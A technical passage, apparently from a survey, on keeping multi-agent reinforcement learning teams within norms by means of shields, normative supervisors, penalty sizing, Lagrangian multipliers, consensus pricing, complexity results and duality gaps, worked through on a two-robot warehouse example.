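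In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. The runner's mask therefore has to block the doors if it must allow for the others leaving their plates at any moment, but it can let the runner through under a contract in which they promise to stay.

Contracts do not remove the basic limit on separate masks, so in the two-robot example any single contract still keeps one robot out of aisle A. Adalat and colleagues let the team learn which contract earns more. Training runs in blocks of episodes. The software compares the team's average return under different contracts and favours those that have done well recently or that it has seldom tried. If BA earned 8, the software could discover that keeping robot 1 out of A is better. It switches contracts only between episodes,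 and only to those that have passed the safety check, so the team complies throughout.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. In three of them, including a warehouse, no set of ordinary separate masks could enforce the chosen norm directly. Where such masks were possible, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using masks, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team. Preparing the contracts can be laborious, since in the largest tasks the software examined up to 12,001 candidates and found at most 390 that were safe.

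### Shields under partial observation

Many shielding methods require all agents to know the situation that the shield refers to, but agents in a Dec-POMDP may not know it. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out that most real tasks do not meet this requirement, and they study how to divide a shield among agents with different observations.

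In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a shield that keeps a list of the situations the team could be in, given what the agent has observed. The shield permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Wider vision shortens the list and usually leaves more actions available.

Yang and Yoshida's method can guide even agents that see nothing. Such an agent always receives the same observation, so a mask based only on that observation could never change. Instead, the designer writes down a sequence of safe team positions. Each shield follows this sequence step by step and determines when its agent moves, which works as long as the agents start from the expected positions.

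These methods need a model of the environment and a written norm. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis drop both requirements and train the shield instead. They do this in environments where every agent sees the full state. The induction proof still needs a correct safe region, and a shield learned from experience may miss a rare danger that never occurred in training.

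### Supervisors that reason about norms

A mask normally uses a fixed rule for each situation, which becomes unwieldy if the norms have many exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues instead use a normative supervisor, a program that applies deontic logic while the agent is running. The supervisor describes the current situation as facts, such as "the load is urgent" and "the zone is empty", works out which norms apply, and removes the actions that would break them. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor can look for the least serious violation, whereas a simple mask would leave the agent with no permitted action.

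The supervisor may also need constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, crossing a yellow line may count as entering the packing zone. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a later version of Neufeld's approach in which the software uses such norms to detect violations and reports them to the agent. The agent then learns a policy that puts compliance before reward.

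Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adds advisers that reason with arguments. In formal argumentation, one argument can defeat another, and a third can restore the first by defeating its attacker. For example, if the packing zone is closed to robots, the argument "the load is urgent and the zone is empty" defeats the ban, but "the sensor that checks the zone is faulty" restores it. Advisers can represent people with different interests, and the system can show which arguments led to its decision. Its agents choose actions by a form of lexicographic selection, which gives one criterion priority over another, so they do not necessarily have a strict mask, and the induction proof does not automatically apply to them.

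Alcaraz also investigates norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to create the conditions for an exception. If a robot can mark its own load as urgent, it may learn to mark every load as urgent and take the shortcut through the packing zone whenever the zone is empty. The mask permits this because the robot follows the norm as written. The designer would have to stop the robot from changing the label, or add a norm about when it may do so.

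### Return under a mask

A mask can guarantee compliance yet leave a team achieving almost nothing. Yang and Yoshida tested two shields, one cautious and one permissive, on small grids where agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents chose at random from the available actions, so the results reflect the shields, not learning. The cautious shield often made agents stay where they were, while the permissive one left as many safe moves as the method could find. The following results are for a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles.

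| Agents | How far they see | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield fails | Runs in which all reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 cells | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
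| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields prevented all collisions, but with two agents the cautious one reduced the success rate to less than a fifth of the rate without a shield. The permissive shield did far better when the agents could see two cells. When they saw less, it often failed, meaning that it could find no action certain to be safe. A collision rate of zero therefore doesn't show that the agents could always continue.

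A mask also doesn't determine when agents use the actions it permits. In the mobile network, the mask enforces the energy budget, but a base station with enough energy for half the episode could stay on until its budget ran out and then serve nobody. Jeong and colleagues discourage this through the reward. They divide the episode into periods and give a very low score for any period in which a user receives no service.

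Adalat and colleagues prove that if at least one of the contracts permits the best safe joint policy, restricting the team to those contracts doesn't lower the highest return it could achieve. They don't guarantee that the software will select such a contract or that the agents will learn the policy.

In the original two-robot example, a mask that keeps robot 2 out of aisle A makes the team follow the norm from the first episode, whatever the robots have learned. But the team earns nothing if robot 1 always takes A. The team meets a reward threshold of 5 only if robot 1 learns to take B often enough, and the mask doesn't teach it to do so.

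## Penalties, bonuses and adjustable multipliers

A designer can change the reward so that agents learn to avoid forbidden actions, instead of removing those actions. The agents can still break the norm, so this is a form of sanction applied during training. Whether they comply depends on the size of the penalties and bonuses, which the designer can fix in advance or let the training algorithm adjust.

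### Fixed penalties and bonuses

MOISE+MARL applies penalties through its role reward guide and bonuses through its goal reward guide. Both guides change the reward of the whole team. If one transporter robot drives into the packing zone and the penalty is 2, the shared reward falls by 2, and the learning algorithm has to determine which robot caused the drop.

Soulé and colleagues weight the bonuses with a formula containing a small number, ε, which appears to be there to prevent division by zero but also determines how much more an obligation counts than a permission. An obligation weighs about 100 times as much with ε = 0.01, and about 1,000 times as much with ε = 0.001. The weights can also make the bonuses much larger than the role penalties. With ε = 0.01, a basic bonus of 5 for an obligatory delivery becomes 500, so a robot could break its role 249 times at a penalty of 2 and still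 have a net gain. Permissions aren't neutral either, since the bonus rewards the robot for doing what it is merely allowed to do.

If the goal reward guide adds its bonus again at every later step, as the formula implies, it also affects when the robots deliver. Suppose a permitted delivery has a bonus of 5 and a task reward of 1. A robot that makes its first delivery one step earlier gains almost 5, which is almost as much as it would gain from five more deliveries. It would learn to rush the first delivery, perhaps by taking the nearest load instead of the urgent one. Later deliveries don't increase the bonus, because the history already contains the pattern. If the episode ends when the team has filled every order, the robot also gains almost 5 for each step it delays the last delivery.

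The designer can avoid this by attaching the bonus to a change in a monitor's state. The robot then earns the bonus of 5 once, when the state changes from "not delivered" to "delivered". If the designer wants to reward every delivery, the monitor has to reset, and a robot might learn to pick up the load it has just put down and deliver it again. The monitor should therefore reset only when the robot lifts a new load from a shelf.

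Bonuses can also help agents learn without changing which joint policy is best. The designer gives each monitor state q a value Φ(q), sets Φ to 0 at the end of the episode, and adds γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the reward at each step, where q′ is the next monitor state. Over an episode, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(q₀), where q₀ is the starting state, whatever the agents do. This kind of bonus therefore can't enforce an obligation, because a team that gets more reward by ignoring the obligation without the bonus also does with it.

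The paper by Soulé and colleagues weights the role penalty inconsistently. The formula multiplies the penalty by 1 minus the role's hardness, while the prose multiplies it by the hardness. For a penalty of 2, the two versions give the following results.

| Hardness | Penalty in the formula | Penalty in the prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, but the mask already prevents the action |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
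| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The formula makes more sense than the prose version, because the penalty takes over as the mask weakens. In the prose version, a role with a hardness of 0 has no effect. The experiments may have used the prose version. In the cooking task, agents with a hardness of 0 broke the rules at a rate of 7.1%, the same as agents trained without rules, although Soulé and colleagues may simply have reported one result twice.

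### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-robot example, let w be the penalty when both robots enter aisle A. Their altered return is then 10 − w if both take A, 6 if both take B, and 0 otherwise. Both taking B is the best choice only if:

10 − w < 6, so w > 4

With a penalty of 3, the team still does best by taking A, and its altered return is 7. A designer who compares that return with a threshold of 7 will conclude that the team has succeeded, even though it breaks the norm in every episode.

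A fixed penalty also can't make the robots use a violation budget of one episode in four. If the penalty is below 4, always taking A is best, and if it is above 4, always taking B is best. At exactly 4, A, B and every mixture of them are equally good.

A penalty just above 4 may not be enough if the robots have already learned to take A. If one of them switches to B on its own, the team earns 0, so neither robot gains by leaving A unless the penalty exceeds 10. If they instead start by choosing A or B with equal probability, a robot averages (10 − w)/2 when it takes A and 3 when it takes B, so any penalty above 4 steers both towards B. It is therefore better to apply the penalty from the start of training than to add it later.

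More generally, let V* be the highest expected return of any joint policy that keeps the norm, and C(π) the average number of violations under π. The penalty per violation must satisfy:

w > (V(π) − V*)/C(π), for every joint policy π that breaks the norm

Rare violations can need the largest penalties. Suppose that the team takes a shortcut through the packing zone once per episode, which adds 4 to its reward, and that the norm forbids entering the zone only while a person is inside it, which happens on 1% of trips. The penalty then has to exceed 4/0.01 = 400 to outweigh the gain. The robots will also seldom receive this penalty, so they need many episodes to learn how much it matters.

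Rosen (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains*, outlines a doctoral project that aims to calculate weights large enough that norms always take priority. It would rank the norms and put task reward last. Rosen considers deterministic policies. A finite problem has only finitely many of these, so there is a smallest positive violation rate to use in a calculation like the one above. The team version is still planned, and it would need a separate test for the reward threshold because a team that puts reward last may earn too little.

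### A multiplier that training adjusts

Finding the right penalty in advance requires knowing what the team can gain by breaking the norm, which is usually something the designer learns only through training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead records violations as a separate cost and adjusts the penalty as it goes. The problem is to maximise V(π) while keeping C(π) within a violation budget d. The algorithm combines the two in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

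L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for one violation. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which alternates between changing the policy to increase L and changing λ to decrease L. The algorithm for a team that trains centrally follows.

```
1  choose a budget d, a step size η and a starting value for λ
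2  repeat
3      run a batch of episodes with the current joint policy
4      record the task reward and the violation cost separately
5      update one predictor of later reward and one of later cost
6      score each action:  reward advantage − λ × cost advantage
7      make actions with high scores more likely
8      λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))
9  until the policies and λ settle
10 test the saved policies on reward and cost separately
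```

In line 1, λ often starts low, so the agents first learn the task. The predictors in line 5, called critics, are usually neural networks and can use information about the whole team during training.

In line 6, an action's advantage is how much it increases the predicted total compared with the policy's average choice. Suppose driving through the packing zone has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1. Its score is 2 when λ is 1 but −1 when λ is 4, so line 7 makes this shortcut more likely at first and less likely once λ has risen to 4. Line 8 raises λ when the team exceeds its budget and lowers it when the team is under budget. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

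*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends updating the policy quickly and the multiplier λ slowly. If λ changes again before the agents have adapted to it, the algorithm reacts to the results of an outdated policy.

For the two robots, let the budget be 1/4 and the step size 1. To keep the calculation short, suppose the team finds its best joint choice in every round and takes B when A and B are equally good.

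| Round | λ before | Best choice | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | both A | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.75 to 3 | both A | 1 in each | 3.75 |
| 6 | 3.75 | both A | 1 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | both B | 0 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 4.25 | both B | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | both B | 0 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.75 | both A | 1 | 4.5 |

From round 6 onwards, the team takes A in one round out of four and earns 7 on average, the best result the budget allows. The multiplier stays close to 4, the reward the team gains from one more violation. A designer can use it to estimate that raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.30 would increase the average return by about 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

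Because the team keeps switching, the saved policy depends on when training stops. A policy saved after round 9 always takes B, and one saved after round 10 always takes A.

Under a strict norm (d = 0), line 8 can never lower λ, because the average cost is never negative. As long as the robots keep exploring, they will sometimes both enter aisle A, and λ will rise further each time. Programmers therefore often cap λ. A designer can also set a small positive budget during training and use a mask afterwards.

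Researchers disagree on how closely this method solves the original problem. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version equivalent. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes the Lagrangian version as generally an approximation that is exact under certain conditions. Those conditions can fail for decentralised teams, whose agents randomise independently.

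### Making the reward threshold the constraint

The standard method maximises reward within a violation budget, so the designer can compare the result with the threshold s only afterwards. The reverse form puts the threshold into the training problem:

minimise C(π), subject to V(π) ≥ s

The multiplier is now a price on missing reward, and the algorithm raises it whenever the team earns too little:

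λ ← max(0, λ + η × (s − average return))

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, used this form for single robots. Robots that maximise reward alone often switch their motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out the machine. Bohez and colleagues therefore minimised control effort while requiring a minimum level of success at the task. A count of norm violations could replace control effort in the same formula.

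For the two robots, the algorithm compares a value of 10λ − 1 if both take A with 6λ if both take B. Taking A is better only when λ is above 1/4, the inverse of the penalty of 4 in the standard form. The minimum number of violations needed to reach the reward threshold s is zero for s = 5 and an average of one in four episodes for s = 7. With s = 11, no joint policy earns enough, and λ rises without limit. If the minimum is above zero, no joint policy can reach the threshold without ever breaking the norm. But a learning algorithm may miss the minimum, so a few remaining violations don't prove that the requirements conflict.

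Reward constraints are harder to satisfy at the start of training than violation budgets. A new team may break few prohibitions because it does very little, but it will rarely earn enough reward. The multiplier can then become very large and make learning unstable. Bohez and colleagues prevent this by weighting the return by λ/(λ + 1) and the cost by 1/(λ + 1), so the weights add up to 1 however large λ becomes. At λ = 99, the return has 99% of the weight. They start λ at its maximum, so the agent learns the task first and reduces the cost later. In a real warehouse, the robots would therefore break norms while learning to deliver loads.

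A minimum average speed allows a walking robot to alternate between running and standing still, so Bohez and colleagues also let λ vary with the robot's state. Training can then apply the requirement in every state the robot visits. They also give the policy the threshold as an input and train it on many thresholds at once. For a team, this would let the designer choose s after training and see how many violations each choice requires.

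### Constrained training for teams

Two methods from 2021 are the usual baselines for teams. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds the adjustable multiplier to MAPPO, a common policy gradient method for teams. MACPO (Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation) limits how far each update can change a policy and selects updates that should keep the estimated cost within the budget.

Both respond to costs the agents have just incurred. Patel and Truong (2026) argue in *Co2PO* that many violations happen because agents misjudge one another's timing or intentions, which a larger penalty does little to correct. In their method, each agent predicts whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent writes a short message to a shared memory, summarising its position and stating what it intends to do and whether it will give way. Other agents read up to three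 relevant messages before they act. Training still uses a multiplier, and it also applies a small penalty to each message so that agents write only when necessary.

Patel and Truong tested the method on four tasks in which agents control simulated moving bodies and must avoid unsafe behaviour. The cost budget was 25 per episode. They measured feasible return, the best average return at any checkpoint where the average cost was within the budget.

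| Method | Mean feasible return | Mean final cost | Highest average cost, by task | Test episodes over budget, by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 866 | 525 | 305–826 | 50–76% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 3–4 | 0% |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 0–27 | 0–1% |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 126–154 | 29–45% |

Co2PO's feasible return was about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its agents exceeded the budget far more often. Since Patel and Truong tested the agents throughout training, many of these violations may come from early policies, and the average cost was within the budget by the end. The method might therefore suit a team that trains in a simulator, but not one that must comply while it learns.

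MAPPO-Lagrangian used only a small part of its budget, which suggests that its multiplier λ was too high. λ started at 0.78 with a step size of 0.00001, so at a cost of 1.5 the update in line 8 would lower it by only about 0.0002. Co2PO started λ at 0.1 and used a step size 50 times as large. These settings could account for some of the difference, but another of Patel and Truong's tests suggests that Co2PO's shared memory contributed. When they removed it, the feasible return fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another. MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 1,904 and 1,374 on the same tasks.

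They also tried three navigation tasks, called MultiGoal. On one, no method incurred any costs, so the budget made no difference, and HAPPO, a method without constraints, earned the most reward. On the other two, every method exceeded the budget in every test episode. Communication did not solve this, at least within the same amount of training.

### Agreeing on the price

A central training algorithm normally holds the multiplier. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) give each agent its own copy, which changes while the agents work. Their example is a district of buildings that draw electricity from a shared grid. Each building has solar panels and a battery, and can postpone some of its demand. The goal is to minimise the buildings' energy costs while keeping their total average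 use below a limit c.

Each building learns a policy that takes λ as an input. Training exposes it to many values of λ, so it learns how to behave at each price. During operation, the N buildings update their prices at every step:

1. Each building compares its own use with an equal share of the limit: λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α × (useᵢ − c/N)), where α is the step size.
2. It then moves λᵢ part of the way towards the average of its neighbours' multipliers.

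The second step matters because the limit applies to the whole district, while the first step compares each building with an equal share. A building with twice the usual demand will exceed its share even when the district is within the limit. In the experiment, when buildings did not exchange multipliers, those with high demand raised their own to the maximum of 15, and the district stayed within the grid limit only by postponing demand forever. When neighbours averaged their multipliers, the same policies met the demand and stayed within the limit.

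Fixed multipliers worked poorly. The test needed two, one for the grid limit and one to prevent endless postponement. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 414 pairs of values, and only seven pairs met both requirements. With adjustable multipliers, seven buildings that communicated only with their neighbours came within 0.2% of the cost achieved with a single central multiplier, and they met the grid limit in all ten runs. The method also worked with 1,000 buildings.

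With one round of averaging per step, the theory bounds the long-run excess over the limit by:

L√N × ρασ/(1 − ρ) + N × e

Here L measures how strongly a building's use responds to the price, ρ is a number below 1 that is smaller in better-connected networks, σ measures how much the buildings' use differs, and e is the error of the learned policies. More communication reduces the first term but not the second. The bound also assumes that the average price settles at the best value. The standard proof of this uses shrinking step sizes, but the experiments used fixed ones.

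The theory requires that no agent's action affect another agent's state, and that rewards and costs be sums of individual contributions. These conditions could hold when a norm limits the electricity that warehouse robots use for charging, but not when robots block one another's way. The two-robot example fails the second condition because neither the reward of 10 nor the violation can be divided into a part for each robot.

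Giving the policy λ as an input could still solve the problem of which policy to save. Suppose that each robot takes A when λ is below 4 and B otherwise, and that both keep updating the same λ after training. They then continue the cycle in the earlier table, breaking the norm in one episode out of four and earning 7 on average. The robots coordinate through λ, so their copies of it must match closely enough for both to choose the same action. If one robot had λ = 3.9 and the other had λ = 4.1, the first would take A, the second would take B, and the team would earn nothing.

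### One model for many prices

Norms that concern pairs of agents, such as the ban on both entering aisle A, need a different structure. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) link every pair of agents and estimate two values for each pair's possible actions, the task reward and a constraint reward that is negative when the pair breaks a norm. The agents multiply the constraint reward by λ and add it to the task reward.

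| Action | Task value | Constraint value | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | −1 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |

The choice switches to the second action when λ passes 0.25. The two estimates are stored separately, so the designer can change λ without retraining. All pairs share one neural network, so the number of networks doesn't grow with the team.

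The agents still have to choose a joint action that suits all the pairs at once. They do this by exchanging messages about the value of each possible action, usually over several rounds. They don't need a central controller, but they must communicate before every move, which many teams in a Dec-POMDP cannot do.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method with 3 to 10 agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. With three agents and moderate penalties, a single model covered 70–82% of the landmarks with safety scores of 93–99%. At every level of safety, its best settings covered at least as many landmarks as the five comparison methods. The other methods each needed a separate model for every trade-off, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, whose multiplier is fixed after training. With ten agents, ordinary MAPPO achieved similar coverage at some settings, though its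 results varied more.

Raising the penalty multiplier λ did not always make the team safer. When λ was 5 or more, the agents moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones. When λ was close to 0, several agents headed for the same landmark, which reduced both coverage and safety. A designer therefore has to test a range of values.

The paper bounds the error in the estimated task values by the sum of four parts:

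| Source of error | How to reduce it |
|---|---|
| Dividing the team's value into pairs | link agents in a way that fits the task |
| Imperfect agreement through messages | use a network of links without loops |
| Limited experience | train on more data |
| Limits of the neural network | use a larger network |

The first two parts are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), and the resulting loss of return can be larger by a further factor of 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 from dividing the team into pairs could therefore reduce the return by up to 20. The bound helps a designer find the source of a problem, but it is too loose to show that a team will reach a particular threshold.

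Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy the agents carry out. The constraint estimates assume that the agents will pursue only the task reward after the next action, but in practice the agents still take the multiplier λ into account. The method therefore tends to overestimate future violations, which makes the agents more cautious than the chosen λ would require. They propose training the estimates with λ as an input, which would remove the mismatch, but leave the experiment to future work.

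## When a joint policy meeting both requirements exists and can be found

If a compliant team stays below the reward threshold s after long training, either no allowed joint policy earns s or the algorithm has missed one that does. More training can help only in the second case. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that a specification might prevent training from reaching the designer's minimum reward, but their method has no step for determining which explanation is correct.

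### Diagnosing a conflict

Norms can only rule out joint policies, so the best return among compliant policies, V*, cannot exceed the best return without norms. Comparing both returns with the reward threshold s helps narrow down why no policy meeting both requirements has been found.

| Best return without norms | Best compliant return V* | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| below s | – | the task cannot yield s | lower s or change the task |
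| at least s | does not exist | every joint policy breaks a norm | relax a norm |
| at least s | below s | the norms and the threshold conflict | lower s to V* or relax a norm |
| at least s | at least s | both requirements are achievable | train longer or change the algorithm |

The two robots cannot meet a reward threshold of 11 under any joint policy. They can meet a threshold of 7 only by breaking the strict norm, but they can meet one of 5 while following it.

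A team that starts in a dead end may have no compliant policy. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) criticise existing safe methods for teams because these methods often overlook such situations.

The exact values in the table are usually too hard to compute, but bounds often suffice. The return of any compliant policy the designer has tested is a lower bound on V*. For an upper bound, the designer can use the best return of a hypothetical central controller that sees the full state and every monitor, chooses all the actions and obeys the same norms. This controller could imitate any compliant team, so its best return is at least V*. Because the controller is a single decision-maker with full information, standard methods can compute that return in time polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions. If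 it is below s, no amount of training will produce a compliant policy that meets the threshold.

The bound can be too high when the robots lack information. For example, robots that can't tell which crates are hazardous must spend time on needless reports, but the controller doesn't have to, so it may reach s even when the robots can't.

When the norms and the threshold s conflict, the designer can find the norms responsible by removing them one at a time. If s is still out of reach without a norm, that norm stays out for the rest of the search. If s becomes reachable, the norm goes back in. The norms that remain at the end conflict with s only in combination, so dropping any one of them resolves this conflict, but the norms left out may contain another.

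Suppose the reward threshold s is 5.5 and the robots have three norms: they must not both be in aisle A, robot 1 must inspect A in at least one episode in ten, and neither may exceed walking speed. The best return under all three norms is 5.4. Removing the speed limit leaves it at 5.4, so that norm doesn't cause the shortfall. Removing only the inspection norm raises the best return to 6, and removing only the ban on sharing the aisle raises it to 10. The designer can therefore relax either of these norms or lower s to 5.4.

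### Choosing the norms

A designer who is free to change the norms can also ask whether a better set exists. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz posed the classic version of this question in their 1990s work on social laws for artificial agents. In their model, a social law forbids certain actions in certain states. A law is useful if every agent can still get from any of its important states to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. It must therefore forbid enough to keep agents from obstructing one another, but not so much that they cannot reach their goals. For example, one-way aisles prevent robots from meeting head-on, but if every aisle runs towards the loading dock, no robot can return to the shelves.

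Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Their question concerns goals that each agent must be able to reach, and sets no minimum average reward. Adding a threshold makes some otherwise acceptable laws useless. For example, if the team earned 8 with robot 1 in B and robot 2 in A, it could meet a threshold of 7 when robot 1 is banned from A, but not when robot 2 is. With 20 independent choices of this kind, there are 2²⁰ possible laws, about a million.

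### How hard the question is

Even when the norms are fixed, deciding whether any joint policy meets both requirements is extremely hard in the worst case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy worth at least K over a finite horizon, even with only two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. Provably, no algorithm can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time, while for NP-complete problems this is widely believed but unproven.

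The question without norms is a special case of the question with norms. We can turn any Dec-POMDP and any K into an instance of the question with norms by adding an organisational specification with no norms and setting s = K. Every joint policy is then allowed, so the two questions have the same answer. A method that always answered the question with norms in polynomial time would therefore also answer the question without norms in polynomial time, which is impossible.

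Strict norms don't make the question harder than this, as long as small monitors can check them. A team that randomises independently in effect draws one deterministic policy for each agent before the episode. If violations must have probability zero, every combination the team may draw must comply, and at least one earns at least the average return, so the designer only has to consider deterministic policies. A computer can check one by going through every joint history, adding up the expected return and confirming that no monitor detects a violation. This takes exponential time, so the problem is still in NEXP.

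These results describe the worst case, but a particular specification may make the problem easy. If the roles allow only one action for each observation, only one joint policy remains, and the designer just has to calculate its return.

### When roles make the problem easier

Roles reduce the number of actions each agent must consider, so one might expect them to lower the complexity. Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2002) examined this with the R-COM-MTDP model ("Roles and Communication in a Markov Team Decision Process"). Its agents alternate between role-taking steps and action steps, and an agent can perform only the actions of its current role.

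Roles alone make no difference to the worst case. Nair and colleagues showed how to convert any problem in their model into one without roles by adding a feature to the state that records whether the team is choosing roles or acting. Fixing the roles in advance doesn't help in general either, because a Dec-POMDP with fewer actions is still a Dec-POMDP.

The complexity does fall if the roles separate the agents' work completely. Nair and colleagues call this role decomposition and require three conditions:

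- Each agent's local state changes only in response to that state and the agent's own action.
- Other agents don't affect what it observes.
- The team's reward is the sum of separate rewards, each depending on one agent's local state and action.

The team's problem then splits into one problem per agent. In Amato's example of two agents over five steps, a designer who searched each agent's policies separately would have to consider about 4.3 billion policies in total, instead of 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

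The following results concern deciding whether a team can earn a given total reward. Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, while PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with polynomial memory but probably take more than polynomial time.

| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication | Role decomposition, no communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
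| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Even together, they may not reveal it | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Each agent sees its own local state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete | P |

A warehouse team rarely meets the three conditions, because robots block one another's way and filling an order takes both a transporter and an inventory manager. A team norm, such as the ban on both robots entering aisle A, also links the agents, even if the task separates and each robot earns its own reward. A limit on the sum of the agents' costs is easier to handle, because a Lagrange multiplier turns it into a penalty that each agent can account for separately, as in the district of buildings that share an electricity grid.

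Nair and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are not exactly decomposable, so treating them as if they were loses some reward. They compare this loss with the reward lost to communication. For instance, if planning for each robot separately loses 10 units of reward, and sharing all observations reduces reward by at most 0.4 per step over 20 steps, communication loses at most 8 units and is the better choice.

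### The duality gap

When a norm has a violation budget d, the multiplier method gives another upper bound on the best return. Any joint policy within the budget has C(π) ≤ d, so for every λ ≥ 0, subtracting λ(C(π) − d) from its return V(π) cannot lower it. The best return within the budget is therefore at most the highest value of V(π) − λ(C(π) − d) over all joint policies. The most useful bound is the lowest one over all λ ≥ 0. If it equals the best return within the budget, strong duality holds. Otherwise, the difference is the duality gap.

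For a single agent, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of policies. A team that randomises independently can have a positive gap. Let robot 1 enter aisle A with probability p and robot 2 with probability q. Their return and cost are:

V = 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q) = 16pq − 6(p + q) + 6

C = pq

The budget is 1/4. For a given violation rate c = pq, the return is highest when p + q is smallest, which happens at p = q = √c. The best return at that rate is:

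16c − 12√c + 6

This equals 6 when c = 0, falls to 3.75 at c = 9/64 and rises to 4 at c = 1/4. The robots therefore do best within the budget by always taking B, which earns 6.

The multiplier method compares only the four deterministic choices, because its expression is linear in p and in q separately and so reaches its maximum at a corner. Taking different aisles is never better than both taking B.

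| λ | Both take A: 10 − 0.75λ | Both take B: 6 + 0.25λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 4, so the gap is 1. This bound rules out any team meeting a threshold above 7 within the budget. It does not settle whether a team can meet a threshold of 6.5, although independent robots cannot.

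The gap also appears when the designer minimises violations subject to a reward threshold. For s = 7, the multiplier method gives a minimum violation rate of 25%. Independent robots must each enter A about 83% of the time, which breaks the norm in 68% of episodes.

A shared signal or schedule closes the gap by letting the robots combine "both take A" with "both take B" without the mismatched pairs, which earn nothing. This raises the best return from 6 to 6 + 4d.

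| Violation budget d | Best return, independent robots | Best return, shared signal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 9/16 | 6 | 8.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/4 | 7.61 | 9 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robots can share a signal without communicating during the task, because the designer can store the same list of random numbers on both before they start.

The gap in the first row is zero because, under a strict norm, one deterministic joint policy is always among the best, so shared randomness cannot improve the result. A large enough multiplier then makes the penalty for any violation outweigh the reward gained from it, and the bound equals V*. A nonzero gap is a problem only for designers who tolerate some violations or set requirements on averages.

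### Proof of the gap, and its consequences for training

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) showed in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that earlier analyses of multiplier methods for teams either relied on strong duality without proving it or established only weaker forms of convergence. In their setting every agent sees the full state, so missing information doesn't cause the difficulty.

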